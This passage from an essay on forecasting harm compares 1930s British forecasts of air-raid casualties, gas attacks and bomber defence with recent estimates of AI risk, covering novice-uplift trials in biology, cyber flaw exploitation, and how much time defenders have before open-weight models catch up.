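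It didn't come from the total weight of bombs. About 71,000 tons fell on the United Kingdom during the war, nearly twice the 36,000. But they caused only 295,000 casualties, or about 4.2 per ton, largely because so many fell outside crowded cities. Even within the London region, the rate in early 1941 ranged from 2.9 per ton where fewer than five people lived on each acre to about 20 where more than forty did. Using 17.5 as the rate for a large city, the error splits up like this:

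| Part of the estimate | 1937 forecast | Whole war | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs | 36,000 | 71,000 | 0.51 |
| Casualties per ton on a large city | 50 | 17.5 | 2.9 |
| Average rate, as a share of the large-city rate | 100% | 24% | 4.2 |
| Total casualties | 1,800,000 | 295,000 | 6.1 |

The factors in the last column multiply to about 6 (0.51 × 2.9 × 4.2, allowing for rounding). The biggest error was assuming that every ton would land on a crowded city. The forecast of deaths was too high by a factor of ten, worse than the forecast of casualties, because only a fifth of the casualties died. The weight of bombs dropped is uncertain. German claims add up to about 174,000 tons, and if they were true, the real number of casualties per ton would be even lower.

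The table leaves out timing, which was essential to the knock-out blow. Officials expected the bombing to start with the war, but it started a year later. It was also much slower than expected. Even if all 57,000 tons that fell by the end of 1941 had fallen during the nine months of the main raids, the average would have been about 210 tons a day instead of the expected 600. London alone was expected to receive nearly 10,000 tons in a fortnight, more than aircraft dropped on it in the whole war. The slower pace gave people time to repair houses, send children away and get used to the raids.

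Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008) combines the most pessimistic official assumptions from about 1938 and compares the result with actual casualties. On these assumptions, the knock-out blow would have been about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz, the main German bombing campaign of 1940–41, but only about ten times as bad as the whole war. So anyone who says how wrong a forecast of harm was should also give the period being compared.

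It's hard to know how much of the error in the multiplier came from bad arithmetic and how much from good preparation. Shelters and evacuation saved lives, and Britain had them partly because of the frightening forecasts, so the forecasts helped prevent some of the deaths they predicted. Titmuss nevertheless thinks the gap between 50 casualties per ton and the real rate is far too wide for technical explanations alone. He also blames uncritical use of the old figures and a lack of research on high explosive, which the government had been unwilling to fund. The expectation of daylight raids doesn't explain much of the gap either. Daylight raids caused about 50% more casualties per ton than night raids, but the Air Staff had taken its figure of 50 from night raids.

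### Expecting the wrong kinds of harm

In October 1938, eighteen mental health experts suggested in a report to the Ministry of Health that air raids might cause three psychiatric casualties for every physical one. Applied to the government's casualty estimates, this ratio implied three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other neuroses in six months.

Nothing like this happened. According to Titmuss's chapter *Argument of Strain*, fewer patients attended hospitals and clinics with neurotic illnesses during the raids. In 1941 the suicide rate among women was a fifth below its average for 1934–38. In a study of more than 28,000 clinic cases from 1940–42, psychiatrists connected only about 3% with air raids.

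People may have been afraid without it showing in these figures. Clinics don't count people who suffer at home, and suicide rates usually fall in wartime, even in neutral countries. But an epidemic of three million cases would have been very hard to miss.

The psychiatrists had reasoned largely from soldiers in the First World War, and sometimes only from those who had broken down, which was selection bias. The government again had better evidence before the Second World War began. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona reported no marked rise in acute mental illness there during the Spanish Civil War.

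Officials and scientists gave little thought to people who would survive a raid but lose their homes. In built-up areas, a ton of high explosive destroyed about ten houses, made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged 80 more. For every civilian who died, 35 had to leave their homes, at least temporarily. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless at some point. Planners may have overlooked this problem partly because of the inflated multiplier, since anyone who expected each ton to kill 24 people would naturally think about hospitals and burials before temporary housing.

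Even a forecast that people remembered as a success left out the people who would lose their homes. In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood estimated what 500 bombers would do to Coventry. A government book later claimed that the real raid exactly confirmed their figures, but Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers took part and that they dropped half as many bombs as the forecast assumed. If the damage did match, each bomb was about twice as destructive as the two scientists had expected.

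Some of the harm came from the precautions. Titmuss counted about 6,500 extra accidental deaths among children and old people in the early years of the war, many of them from falls, which the blackout made more likely. About 130 children drowned in the emergency water tanks that the authorities had put on bombed sites and elsewhere.

### From a model's knowledge to an epidemic

Estimates of harm from AI have the same structure as the air-raid estimates, but they involve more steps and rest on fewer numbers. For an AI system to help someone cause an epidemic, the system must first contain useful information. The person must then be able to use its help in a laboratory, produce a working weapon and use it successfully. It is easy to measure only the first step and then treat the result as if it applied to all of them.

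The best-known figure is that o3 outscored 94% of virologists on written questions (cited in METR 2026). This measures only the first step toward harm, which is how well the model answers. It doesn't show what a beginner could do with the answers.

Several trials published in 2026 did test people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave beginners eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had AI models and the others had only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial by Amazon, in which 527 participants with little scientific training wrote attack plans. Of these, 139 worked on biology. One group used internet search, another used an unreleased AI model, and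 a third wrote plans without the model and then revised them with it. Experts marked the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

The AI company Reflection ran a far smaller trial comparing its own model, Beam, with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Ten people used each model for five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

Only one of the four trials, the Active Site trial, took place in a laboratory. Virologists had badly overestimated its results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

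| Trial | What it tested | Result with AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | Internet only |
| Gupta and colleagues | Written attack plans (biology) | No material uplift | Internet search only |
| Reflection | Written plans | 9 of 10 scored zero with Beam | 8 of 10 scored zero with Kimi K3 |
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | 4 of 77 completed all three | 5 of 76, internet only |

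The 4.16 figure, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, is the one most likely to be repeated as the estimate of 50 casualties per ton was, because it is large and easy to remember. It does not show that AI makes a biological attack four times as likely. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 beginners can produce a workable plan using the internet, and ten of those 50 have the practical skill to carry it out. With AI, 200 can produce a plan. The extra 150 needed more help with the planning, so perhaps only ten of them have the practical skill. The number who succeed then doubles from ten to 20, while the number with a plan quadruples. These figures are invented, but they show why an improvement in one step may not lead to an equal improvement in the next.

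The planning trials have other limits. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the marking scale, for both new and revised plans. This is a demanding rule that could exclude smaller benefits. Only the uplift for radiological weapons met it, and Amazon says the model no longer did after it added safeguards. The experts also estimated how likely the AI-assisted biological plans were to cause at least 100 casualties, and the lowest of their average estimates was 2.6%. Nobody could ethically test that number, so it is an informed guess about the later links, not a measurement. Reflection's trial had no group without AI, so it can't show uplift over the internet, and because most participants scored zero, it provides little evidence about which model is more helpful.

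### What the laboratory trial can rule out

So few people succeeded in the laboratory trial that it had little chance of detecting a modest benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a doubling, but a fivefold increase is unlikely.

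The age of the models matters a lot here. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examines the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. One task began with a choice people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having made this choice correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%.

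Many of the others had received wrong advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might well find more uplift. Only running that trial would settle the matter, since better advice on one step doesn't guarantee success on the next. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience to prevent misuse, because the simplest routes need only basic skills.

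Beginners may not be the right people to test either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. The laboratory trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques.

None of these trials measures production or use. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks that nobody had to combine into one project. The nearest evidence on use is a September 2026 report from Anthropic. According to Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*), the company found five cases of scientists using Claude for biological research that it considered worrying. This is some evidence that people with relevant training ask AI for help with risky work. But a worrying case is not an attack,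 and we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many similar scientists use Claude.

Forecasters have had to guess how success in the laboratory affects the final harm. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 50% of the AI group succeeded. Their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak was then 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% succeeded. They therefore expected ten times the laboratory success to bring only about four times the risk. The direction seems sensible, but the same forecasters had overestimated the results of the first trial, and nobody has data to test the ratio.

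### From a software flaw to an attack

Cyberattacks leave more records than biological weapons do, so it is easier to count what happens further along the chain. As an example, suppose that people record 100,000 software flaws in a year and that attackers exploit 1.4% of them:

100,000 × 0.014 = 1,400 exploited flaws

The 100,000 is the number of flaws discovered, and the 1.4% is the share that were exploited. Defenders find many flaws in order to repair them, so a higher total can even be good news. Anyone who treated every recorded flaw as an attack would overestimate the number of exploited flaws by a factor of about 70, a much worse mistake than the Air Staff's. But the low percentage is only partly reassuring, because if AI helped people find twice as many flaws the next year and the share stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws would double too.

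A real count of exploited flaws would also tend to be too low, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws and victims don't notice every attack. Flaws that attackers have found and kept to themselves don't appear in either figure.

Neither number measures damage. One exploited flaw may affect a single company and another may shut down hospitals in several countries, so the average damage per flaw would depend heavily on a few disasters, just as two raids out of sixteen dominated the Air Staff's sample. A better estimate would need the losses from each exploited flaw over several years, including years when little happened. In the meantime, a hospital can check whether its own software contains flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

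## Allowing for defences and restraint: bombers and poison gas

A forecast of harm can fail because people respond to it. They may build a defence, or they may have the weapon but decide not to use it. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons to expect neither defence nor restraint. Eight years later, fighters guided by radar defeated the German bombers in daylight, and in nearly six years of war neither Britain nor Germany dropped poison gas on the other's cities.

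### A hundred cubic miles of cloud

Closing a debate on disarmament on the eve of Armistice Day, Baldwin warned that "no power on earth" could save ordinary people from air raids, because the bomber would always get through. The line is famous now, but in a later post on Airminded, Holman found that British newspapers of the 1930s seldom quoted it.

Baldwin's next argument is much less famous. He asked MPs to imagine bombers at 20,000 feet or higher, and to think how much air the defenders of a large town would have to search. According to Hansard (1932), he first said up to hundreds of millions of cubic miles, then apologised for not being a mathematician and corrected this to tens or hundreds of cubic miles. If cloud and fog filled 100 cubic miles, he said, nobody could send up enough fighters to have much chance of catching the bombers.

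He was right about cloud. A pilot who can see 300 yards is watching about 0.02 cubic miles of air at any moment, so it would take nearly 5,000 fighters to watch 100 cubic miles. On a clear day a pilot who can see two miles is watching about 33 cubic miles, and three fighters would be enough. (Both distances are assumptions, chosen for illustration.)

On clear days the defenders' main problem was time. Holman explains in his talk on Airminded that London is about 50 miles from the coast, and observers could usually report a raid only once it had crossed the coast. Bombers took around half an hour to fly those 50 miles in the First World War, but only about ten minutes by the Second. The RAF had too few fighters to keep patrols in the air, so its pilots waited on the ground and had to climb once a raid was reported. In the 1930s this left them a margin of five to ten minutes, which a late report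 or a change of course could easily use up. In the RAF's 1934 exercises, most bombers reached their targets without seeing a fighter. Even when the organisers told the defenders where and when to expect the raids, 70% of the bombers got through unhindered.

Baldwin's claim was therefore sound for the means available in 1932. His mistake was to say "It cannot be done" without limiting the claim to that time. In the same speech he called aerial warfare "still in its infancy", but he expected only the attackers to improve. Churchill replied in March 1933, in a debate reported on Papers Past. He agreed about the danger but complained that the speech had caused alarm without offering a solution, and he urged the government to concentrate on air defence. The Daventry test came less than two years later.

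### Radar and the filter room

In March 1936 an MP asked Baldwin, by then prime minister, whether new defences had proved his statement false. According to Hansard's *Air Defence*, Baldwin replied that "valuable progress has been made" but refused to describe it. He also advised MPs to be very wary of press stories about an "invisible curtain" that would stop air attacks.

The progress was in radar. The RAF built a line of coastal stations called Chain Home, which began full-time operation around London in 1938 and covered most of the east and south coasts when war broke out. Holman gives its effective range as 120 miles. After detection, a bomber now had to fly 170 miles to London instead of 50:

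- without radar: 50 miles at 300 mph = 10 minutes
- with radar: 170 miles at 300 mph = 34 minutes

But a radar station alone could not guide a pilot to a bomber. Its bearings could be wrong by as much as 12 degrees, or about 21 miles at a range of 100 miles. It measured distance much more accurately, so a "filter room" at Fighter Command's headquarters combined reports from several stations into a single track. The stations faced out to sea, so once a raid had crossed the coast, volunteers of the Observer Corps followed it by eye and ear. Controllers then told the pilots by radio where to fly.

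The RAF began working out this last step before it had radar to use. Campbell, in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*, describes trials that her father helped to organise, which began at Biggin Hill in Kent in August 1936. At first the bombers flew straight along agreed courses, and fighters intercepted them in 26 of 28 runs. When the bombers could turn as they liked, some interceptions failed. By April 1937, in 85% of twenty trials, the controllers could bring fighters within three miles of a bomber that was changing height, speed and course. Radar then supplied the early positions that this method needed.

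Three miles is often close enough in daylight but useless at night. In February 1936 Watson-Watt predicted that defensive success in fair weather would drive the enemy to attack at night or through cloud, and his team started work on a radar set that a fighter could carry. Campbell writes that the set was not ready until 1941. German bombers attacked London on 57 consecutive nights from 7 September 1940, and for most of that winter the night defences shot down very few of them.

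Even in daylight, Baldwin's sentence stayed true of most bombers on any one raid. But losses add up over a campaign. Suppose defenders shoot down 5% of the bombers on every raid. After twenty raids without replacements, 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the original force is left. If they shoot down 1%, about 82% is left. A defence can therefore stop a bombing campaign even if nearly all the bombers get through on each raid.

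### Forty tons for London

Forecasts of gas attacks were often simple sums. On 11 July 1928 the Earl of Halsbury, who had helped plan the bombing of Germany in 1918, gave the House of Lords one that people repeated for years. Hansard (1928) has the steps:

1. About 2,000 tons of phosgene, a gas that attacks the lungs, would fill central London to a height of 40 feet with deadly air.
2. That would be a concentration of one part in a million.
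3. A newer arsenic smoke worked at one part in fifty million, so 2,000 / 50 = 40 tons would be enough.

He acknowledged that real bombs wouldn't spread the smoke evenly, but said that even ten times as much would be only 400 tons. He added that one large bomb in Piccadilly Circus would kill everybody between Regent's Park and the Thames.

The worst mistake is in the third step, where Halsbury treated one part in fifty million as a lethal dose. The War Office manual he was reading from gave that concentration as the "limit of tolerance" for five minutes, meaning the most an ordinary person could stand. Haldane, who had helped design early gas masks, wrote in 1925 that these smokes caused terrible pain but that most victims recovered within 48 hours.

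The second step is also wrong. Central London as Halsbury defined it covers roughly 20 square miles, and 2,000 tons of phosgene would make up about one part in 1,400 of the air there. Correcting this would cut the forty tons to less than one, and that amount would still only make people miserable.

The figure of about forty tons kept being repeated, but accounts differed on which chemical it referred to. That December, a cable reprinted as *A Fearful Possibility* (Papers Past) reported Halsbury as saying that 42 tons of mustard gas would wipe out London. A letter in The Spectator, *Air Bombing* (1933), defended the figure of forty tons for arsenic smoke, but admitted how hard it would be to build a bomb that heated the chemical into smoke and survived hitting the ground.

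### What wind and walls do to gas

In *Callinicus*, Haldane mentions another forecast, in which a misplaced decimal point credited ten aeroplanes with the effect of ten thousand. He based his own estimate on a real attack in March 1918, when the Germans fired 150,000 mustard-gas shells into about 20 square miles near Cambrai, an area the size of central London. The shells caused 4,500 casualties, of whom 50 died. He guessed that Londoners with masks might suffer ten times as many casualties from a similar attack, but that the same number of high-explosive shells would kill tens of thousands.

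He returned to the subject in *A. R. P.* (1938), a book on air-raid precautions, with a calculation for phosgene. A one-ton bomb holds enough liquid to make 6,000 cubic feet of gas, and one part in 20,000 kills in five minutes:

6,000 × 20,000 = 120 million cubic feet

That is a layer 12 feet deep over about a third of a square mile, which Haldane rounded up to nearly half. Twenty large bombers could in theory poison the outdoor air of much of central London. But a breeze would carry most of the gas away within about an hour, and he thought it took at least ten times as much to poison people indoors. The inventor A. M. Low had made a similar point about the weather in 1935, calling it "almost impracticable" to gas a city from the air because the gas would nearly always disperse quickly in the English climate (Low, in *The Part of Science*).

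An accident in Hamburg in May 1928 gave some idea of how much difference this made. A tank burst, releasing 11 tons of phosgene, enough by Haldane's calculation to poison over five square miles. The gas caught people outdoors without warning, put 300 in hospital and killed ten.

Halsbury used the same accident to support his forecast, pointing out that the wind had blown the gas away from the city centre and that rain had fallen. His point was reasonable, because one accident in favourable weather can't show what gas would do in worse conditions. Haldane agreed that a different wind would have made the accident much worse.

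Haldane estimated that explosive bombs were perhaps fifty times as deadly as gas, which was too high because he relied on the inflated casualty rates of the time. Hamburg's gas would have taken 15 tons of bombs to carry. At the four or five deaths per ton that Titmuss found in British cities, 15 tons of explosive bombs would have killed 60 to 75 people, about seven times as many as the gas did. This still supports Haldane's conclusion that explosives were deadlier, but a bad wind could make gas kill as many people.

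Cambridge scientists got less reassuring results from experiments in which gas leaked into a sealed room, described in a book published by Victor Gollancz in 1937. They estimated that a concentration able to kill people outside in about two and a half minutes would kill those inside in ten (Papers Past's *Terrible Gas*). This suggests a room gave less protection than Haldane thought, though it would still save people if the wind moved the cloud on within a few minutes.

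Halsbury also attacked the government's plan to make thirty million gas masks, telling the Lords in December 1936 that a mask was useless unless its designers knew which gas it had to stop (Hansard (1936)). Haldane had answered this objection eleven years earlier. Chemists already knew most of the light molecules that form poisonous vapours, and the charcoal in a mask holds heavy ones whatever they are made of. He was less confident about fine smokes. He thought gas a poor weapon against towns, but he still wanted masks for the whole population of London because he considered an undefended city a "standing temptation".

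### Why the main powers held back

Haldane predicted in 1938 that nobody would use gas on a large scale against British towns, and he was right. Baldwin had expected the opposite. He reminded the Commons that Britain had soon copied Germany's use of gas in the First World War, and said that a man with "his back to the wall" would use any weapon he had, whatever he had promised. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China. But Germany never used gas in battle against Britain, America or the Soviet Union, even though it faced defeat in 1945 and still had large stocks.

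Historians give several reasons for the restraint over gas. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied policy, says that Germany and its partners were "presumably deterred" by the risk of retaliation in kind. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, also says that this fear influenced at least the German armed forces. He adds that when the war began, Germany couldn't yet deliver many of its newest agents, was winning without them, and was short of raw materials. Others credit a widely shared belief that gas was wrong.

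The Geneva Protocol can't have been enough to prevent the use of gas, because Italy had ratified it and used gas anyway. Moral objections can't explain Germany's restraint, since its government was murdering enormous numbers of people with gas in death camps. Moral objections were not absolute in Britain either. General Alan Brooke, who commanded the home forces in 1940, later wrote that he had intended to spray mustard gas on the beaches if the Germans landed. A statistical study of wars between states concluded that a norm against gas best explained its decline, but Allison and Herzog (2019), in *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, reply that the study's data contain errors and that it may have missed other causes.

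It is harder to separate the effect of protection from that of fear of retaliation. Ethiopia and China had few masks and little gas to retaliate with, so either lack could explain why their enemies used gas. Spain helps a little, because something other than masks evidently prevented gas raids there. According to Haldane, very few Spanish civilians had respirators, yet Franco's aircraft didn't gas the towns, because the same weight of explosive would kill more people.

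Fear of retaliation also can't explain by itself why gas wasn't used on cities. Britain and Germany both expected retaliation for bombing cities with explosives, and both did it anyway. Overy (1992), in *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939*, concludes that air power failed to deter the major powers in 1939 or 1941. The likeliest explanation, though it is an inference, is that gas offered too little advantage over explosives to be worth provoking an enemy who also had it. Masks helped reduce that advantage, and nobody can say how much gas Germany would have dropped on London if people there hadn't had them.

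### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A warning that leads people to build a defence may look wrong afterwards. Holman argues that people developed radar only because they were worried about the bomber and were looking hard for an answer. If so, the success of the defence in the daylight battles of 1940 doesn't prove that the worriers had exaggerated, because their worry helped make that success possible.

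Any forecaster whose prediction failed can say that a defence prevented the harm. This is harder to use as an excuse if we check whether anyone built the defence in time and whether it changed the outcome. The best evidence of its effect is a similar attack that met no defence.

| Forecast | Defence in time? | Did it change the outcome? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers will get through by day | Yes, by 1940 | Yes, Germany gave up mass daylight raids | Partly defeated by the response |
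| Bombers will get through at night | Not until 1941 | Not in 1940 | Came true |
| Bombing will force surrender within weeks | Shelters, but little to stop night raids | Probably not enough to explain the result | Mostly plain error |
| Forty tons of smoke will kill London | Masks, by 1938 | Never tested | Plain error |
| Enemy aircraft will gas British cities | Masks, by 1938 | Possibly | Undecided |

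In the winter of 1940–41 German bombers reached London at night almost at will, as Baldwin had described, and Britain didn't surrender. Radar therefore doesn't explain why the forecast of a knock-out blow was wrong. Supporters of the forecast could reply that there were fewer bombers than they had assumed and that the raids came a year later than expected, but the number of bombers and the timing were part of the forecast too.

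Forecasters could avoid much of this argument by saying beforehand what would prevent the harm. The forecast "Bombers will destroy London unless we can find them in time" would have looked very good in 1940. Baldwin said no defence was possible, so the success of Britain's air defences counts against his forecast.

### The defenders' margin in AI

The margin over London was the bomber's flying time minus the fighter's climbing time. By analogy, and this is an inference rather than an established measure, the margin for a dangerous AI capability is:

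margin = time until attackers have the capability − time defenders need to prepare

The delay before open-weight models catch up gives a rough figure for the first part. While only a few companies have a capability, they can watch for misuse and block users, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In early December 2026, Raschka estimated this delay at three months, or six for the best American open-weight model. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026). The actual head start may be shorter if attackers steal a model or get around its safeguards, and longer if a company lets defenders use a model before releasing it.

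Anthropic tried to lengthen the head start by giving Mythos to defenders first, from 7 April 2026. If the gap of six to seven months applied to Mythos, an open-weight model would have matched it between early October and early November. By 2 November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. This suggests that the margin for open-source software was negative, though it doesn't show that attackers could find the rest of the flaws, because the gap is an average over many tests.

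Repairs can also be very fast. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, "PHP rushes out emergency patches...", October 2026). News had leaked early, and some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, "PHP2Shell postmortem", December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks ("PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive", October 2026).

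Like London's undefended nights, the decoys showed what an attack could do without defences. The attack worked on a server without the fix, so the warning wasn't simply wrong. It is harder to show that the fixes prevented a disaster, because attackers may not have tried very hard in those five days. Investigators could test this by comparing sites that installed the fix at once with similar sites that waited.

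Changing the cryptography that systems use takes far longer than installing a fix. After reporting weaknesses in some current algorithms, Anthropic and OpenAI, both rich companies with expert staff, brought forward their own switch to newer standards to the first half of 2027. In 2022 the American government gave itself until 2035 to move most of its systems, though on 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to move faster.

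A late switch can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. Cryptographers use a rule associated with Michele Mosca, which says there is already a problem if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until attackers can read it

A hospital may have to keep its records private for 20 years and need three years to switch to new encryption. If attackers will be able to break its present encryption in ten years, a record they copy today will be readable for the last ten of its 20 years. No outsider knows how long it will be before attackers can exploit the weaknesses announced in December. If 2035 arrives without a disaster, critics will probably call the announcement hype. To judge that fairly, they will need to know how many systems had switched by then and what happened to the ones that hadn't.

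## Looking for dangers that nobody announces

Someone who judged every public warning of the 1930s correctly would still have missed much of what was coming. Newspapers printed almost nothing about radar, and nothing about the nerve agents that a German chemist first made in 1936. A danger that arrives after people have dismissed it or failed to notice it is called a miss. (Radar was a defence for Britain, but a German bomber crew would have called it a danger.)

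### Eight countries with the same secret

Between 1934 and 1939, engineers in Britain, Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan, the Netherlands, France and Italy developed radar independently, mostly in secret. German engineers working for the navy detected an aircraft by chance in October 1934, four months before the Daventry test, when it flew through their beam.

The secrecy fooled even specialists. In 1933 Rudolf Kühnhold, a physicist at a German navy research institute, asked the radio company Telefunken about valves for very short wavelengths. Wilhelm Runge of Telefunken told him there weren't any, although the company was already working on them. In 1939 German officers flew an airship along the British coast to find out what the tall new masts were for. Germany had good radar, but the officers didn't recognise the signals from Chain Home, probably because it used much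 longer wavelengths than German radar.

The basic idea of radar was never secret. The French liner Normandie carried a radio device for spotting obstacles in 1935. The magazine editor Hugo Gernsback had also written about something like radar before the war, according to the website RF Cafe's introduction to his *Radio in the Next War* (1948). A newspaper reader could therefore have known that radio waves might detect a ship, but not that Britain was building stations along its coast to detect aircraft.

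### A gas nobody had named

Gerhard Schrader was looking for insecticides at the German chemical company IG Farben when he made tabun in December 1936. A tiny spill soon afterwards shrank his pupils and left him short of breath. Tabun was the first nerve agent, a type of poison that disrupts signals between nerves and muscles. It can kill through the skin as well as the lungs. The German army kept it secret and had about 12,000 tons made during the war. The Allies did not recognise what Germany had until April 1945, after they had captured shells filled with it.

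The experts who warned in 1933 of secret new gases were right, but they couldn't name one, so their warning didn't help anyone design a mask. Professor Parsons had doubted in 1931 that chemists anywhere were making a special effort to find new gases. Schrader was trying to kill insects, not to find new gases.

The Allies had two clues. In 1932 the Berlin chemists Willy Lange and Gerda von Krueger noted in a paper that the vapour of some related compounds had dimmed their sight and made it hard to breathe. In May 1943 the British captured a German chemist in Tunisia who described a new gas that had hardly any smell and shrank the pupils. He was telling the truth, but British experts did little about it. One prisoner's story is weak evidence, and interrogators hear many false ones. Still, chemists at Cambridge were already studying compounds from Lange's paper, so taking the story more seriously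 would have required little extra work.

### Physicists agree to be quiet

Physicists tried to keep fission secret before any government asked them to. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls writing to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February 1939. He suggested that physicists in Britain, France and America discuss fission privately, and publish nothing if it released neutrons. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon, using a gram of radium that Szilard rented with $2,000 borrowed from a friend.

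Fermi's group found the neutrons too. Both groups sent their results to the Physical Review but asked the journal to wait. Fermi favoured publishing but said he would go along with the majority. Then they learned that Joliot's group had sent its results to Nature, which printed them on 18 March.

Fermi now thought secrecy made no sense. Szilard replied that if the Americans held out, Joliot would have to join them, because they would know his results but he wouldn't know theirs. This would have worked only if Joliot cared more about reading American results than about publishing first, and he had just suggested otherwise. George Pegram, who ran the physics department at Columbia, took a few weeks to decide and then chose to publish, partly because Rabi had found a physicist in Illinois who already knew the results. Szilard had told that physicist after getting a promise of secrecy.

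By the end of 1939 physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission. During 1940 an American committee under the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journals to send it fission papers before printing them, and most authors agreed to hold theirs back. An outsider could therefore read nearly all the research on whether a chain reaction was possible, but almost none of the later work on building a bomb.

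### What the American government forecast in 1937

A systematic forecast ought to do better than warnings from whoever happens to be worried. The American government published one in July 1937, which Inouye and Süsskind (1977), in *"Technological Trends and National Policy," 1937*, call the first modern technology assessment. The sociologist William Ogburn directed the work, and Time's *Whither Technology?* put its length at 450,000 words. It was meant to show which new inventions might affect American life in the next 10 to 25 years, according to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), a study of Ogburn's ideas.

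Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) lists thirteen inventions that the committee wanted experts to study at once because they "may soon be widely used". Radar, jet engines and atomic energy aren't on the list, which suggests that the committee didn't give them priority. But such a long report could have discussed them elsewhere, so the list isn't enough to support the common claim that the report missed them.

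The thirteen themselves turned out fairly well. On a rough marking, eight were in wide use by 1962:

- mechanical cotton pickers
- air conditioning
- plastics
- photoelectric cells
- artificial fibres made from cellulose
- synthetic rubber
- television
- car trailers

Science News prints "synthetic fiber" instead of rubber, but a newspaper summary from the time, *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, has rubber. Prefabricated houses, sending pictures by wire, and helicopters had made some progress. Petrol made from coal and crops grown in tanks had made almost none in America. Eight out of thirteen is better than the overall rate Wise found, although several of the eight were already on sale in 1937.

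Radar, jet aircraft and atomic bombs were all in use by 1945, before the period the report was meant to forecast had begun. The report's figures for earlier inventions had suggested a longer wait. It reported that 19 useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913 took an average of 24 years to go from the first working model or patent to practical use, 14 more to reach commercial success and another 12 to reach important use, for a total of 50 years. Ogburn concluded that the delay "is sufficiently slow to permit time for study and planning".

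| Invention | What existed in July 1937 | From serious work to important use |
|---|---|---|
| The report's 19 inventions | All in use | About 50 years on average |
| Jet engine | A public patent and a test engine | 14 years (1930–1944) |
| Atomic bomb | Nothing, since nobody had discovered fission | Under 7 years (1938–1945) |
| Radar | Working sets, kept secret | About 5 years (1935–1940) |

The committee can't fairly be blamed for missing fission, but anyone could have read about the idea of jet engines in a library. NIST's *Bibliography of Unclassified Books and Reports on Gas Turbines, Jet Propulsion* includes books on gas turbines from 1910 and 1912, and the National Bureau of Standards' *Gas Turbines and Jet Propulsion* (1947) describes the principles as known "for many years". The committee also left radar off its list, although the American navy, another part of the same government,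 had tried out a radar set on a destroyer in April 1937.

The average of 50 years also came from inventions that had to find buyers, whereas governments hurrying to prepare for war paid for radar and the bomb. The forecast also depends on when the count starts. Someone who counted 50 years from the first patent for a radio ship detector, in 1904, would have expected radar to become important in 1954.

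### Signs an outsider could have read

A careful outsider could see some signs of danger, though treating them as signs is an inference from these cases. Each sign also produced false alarms.

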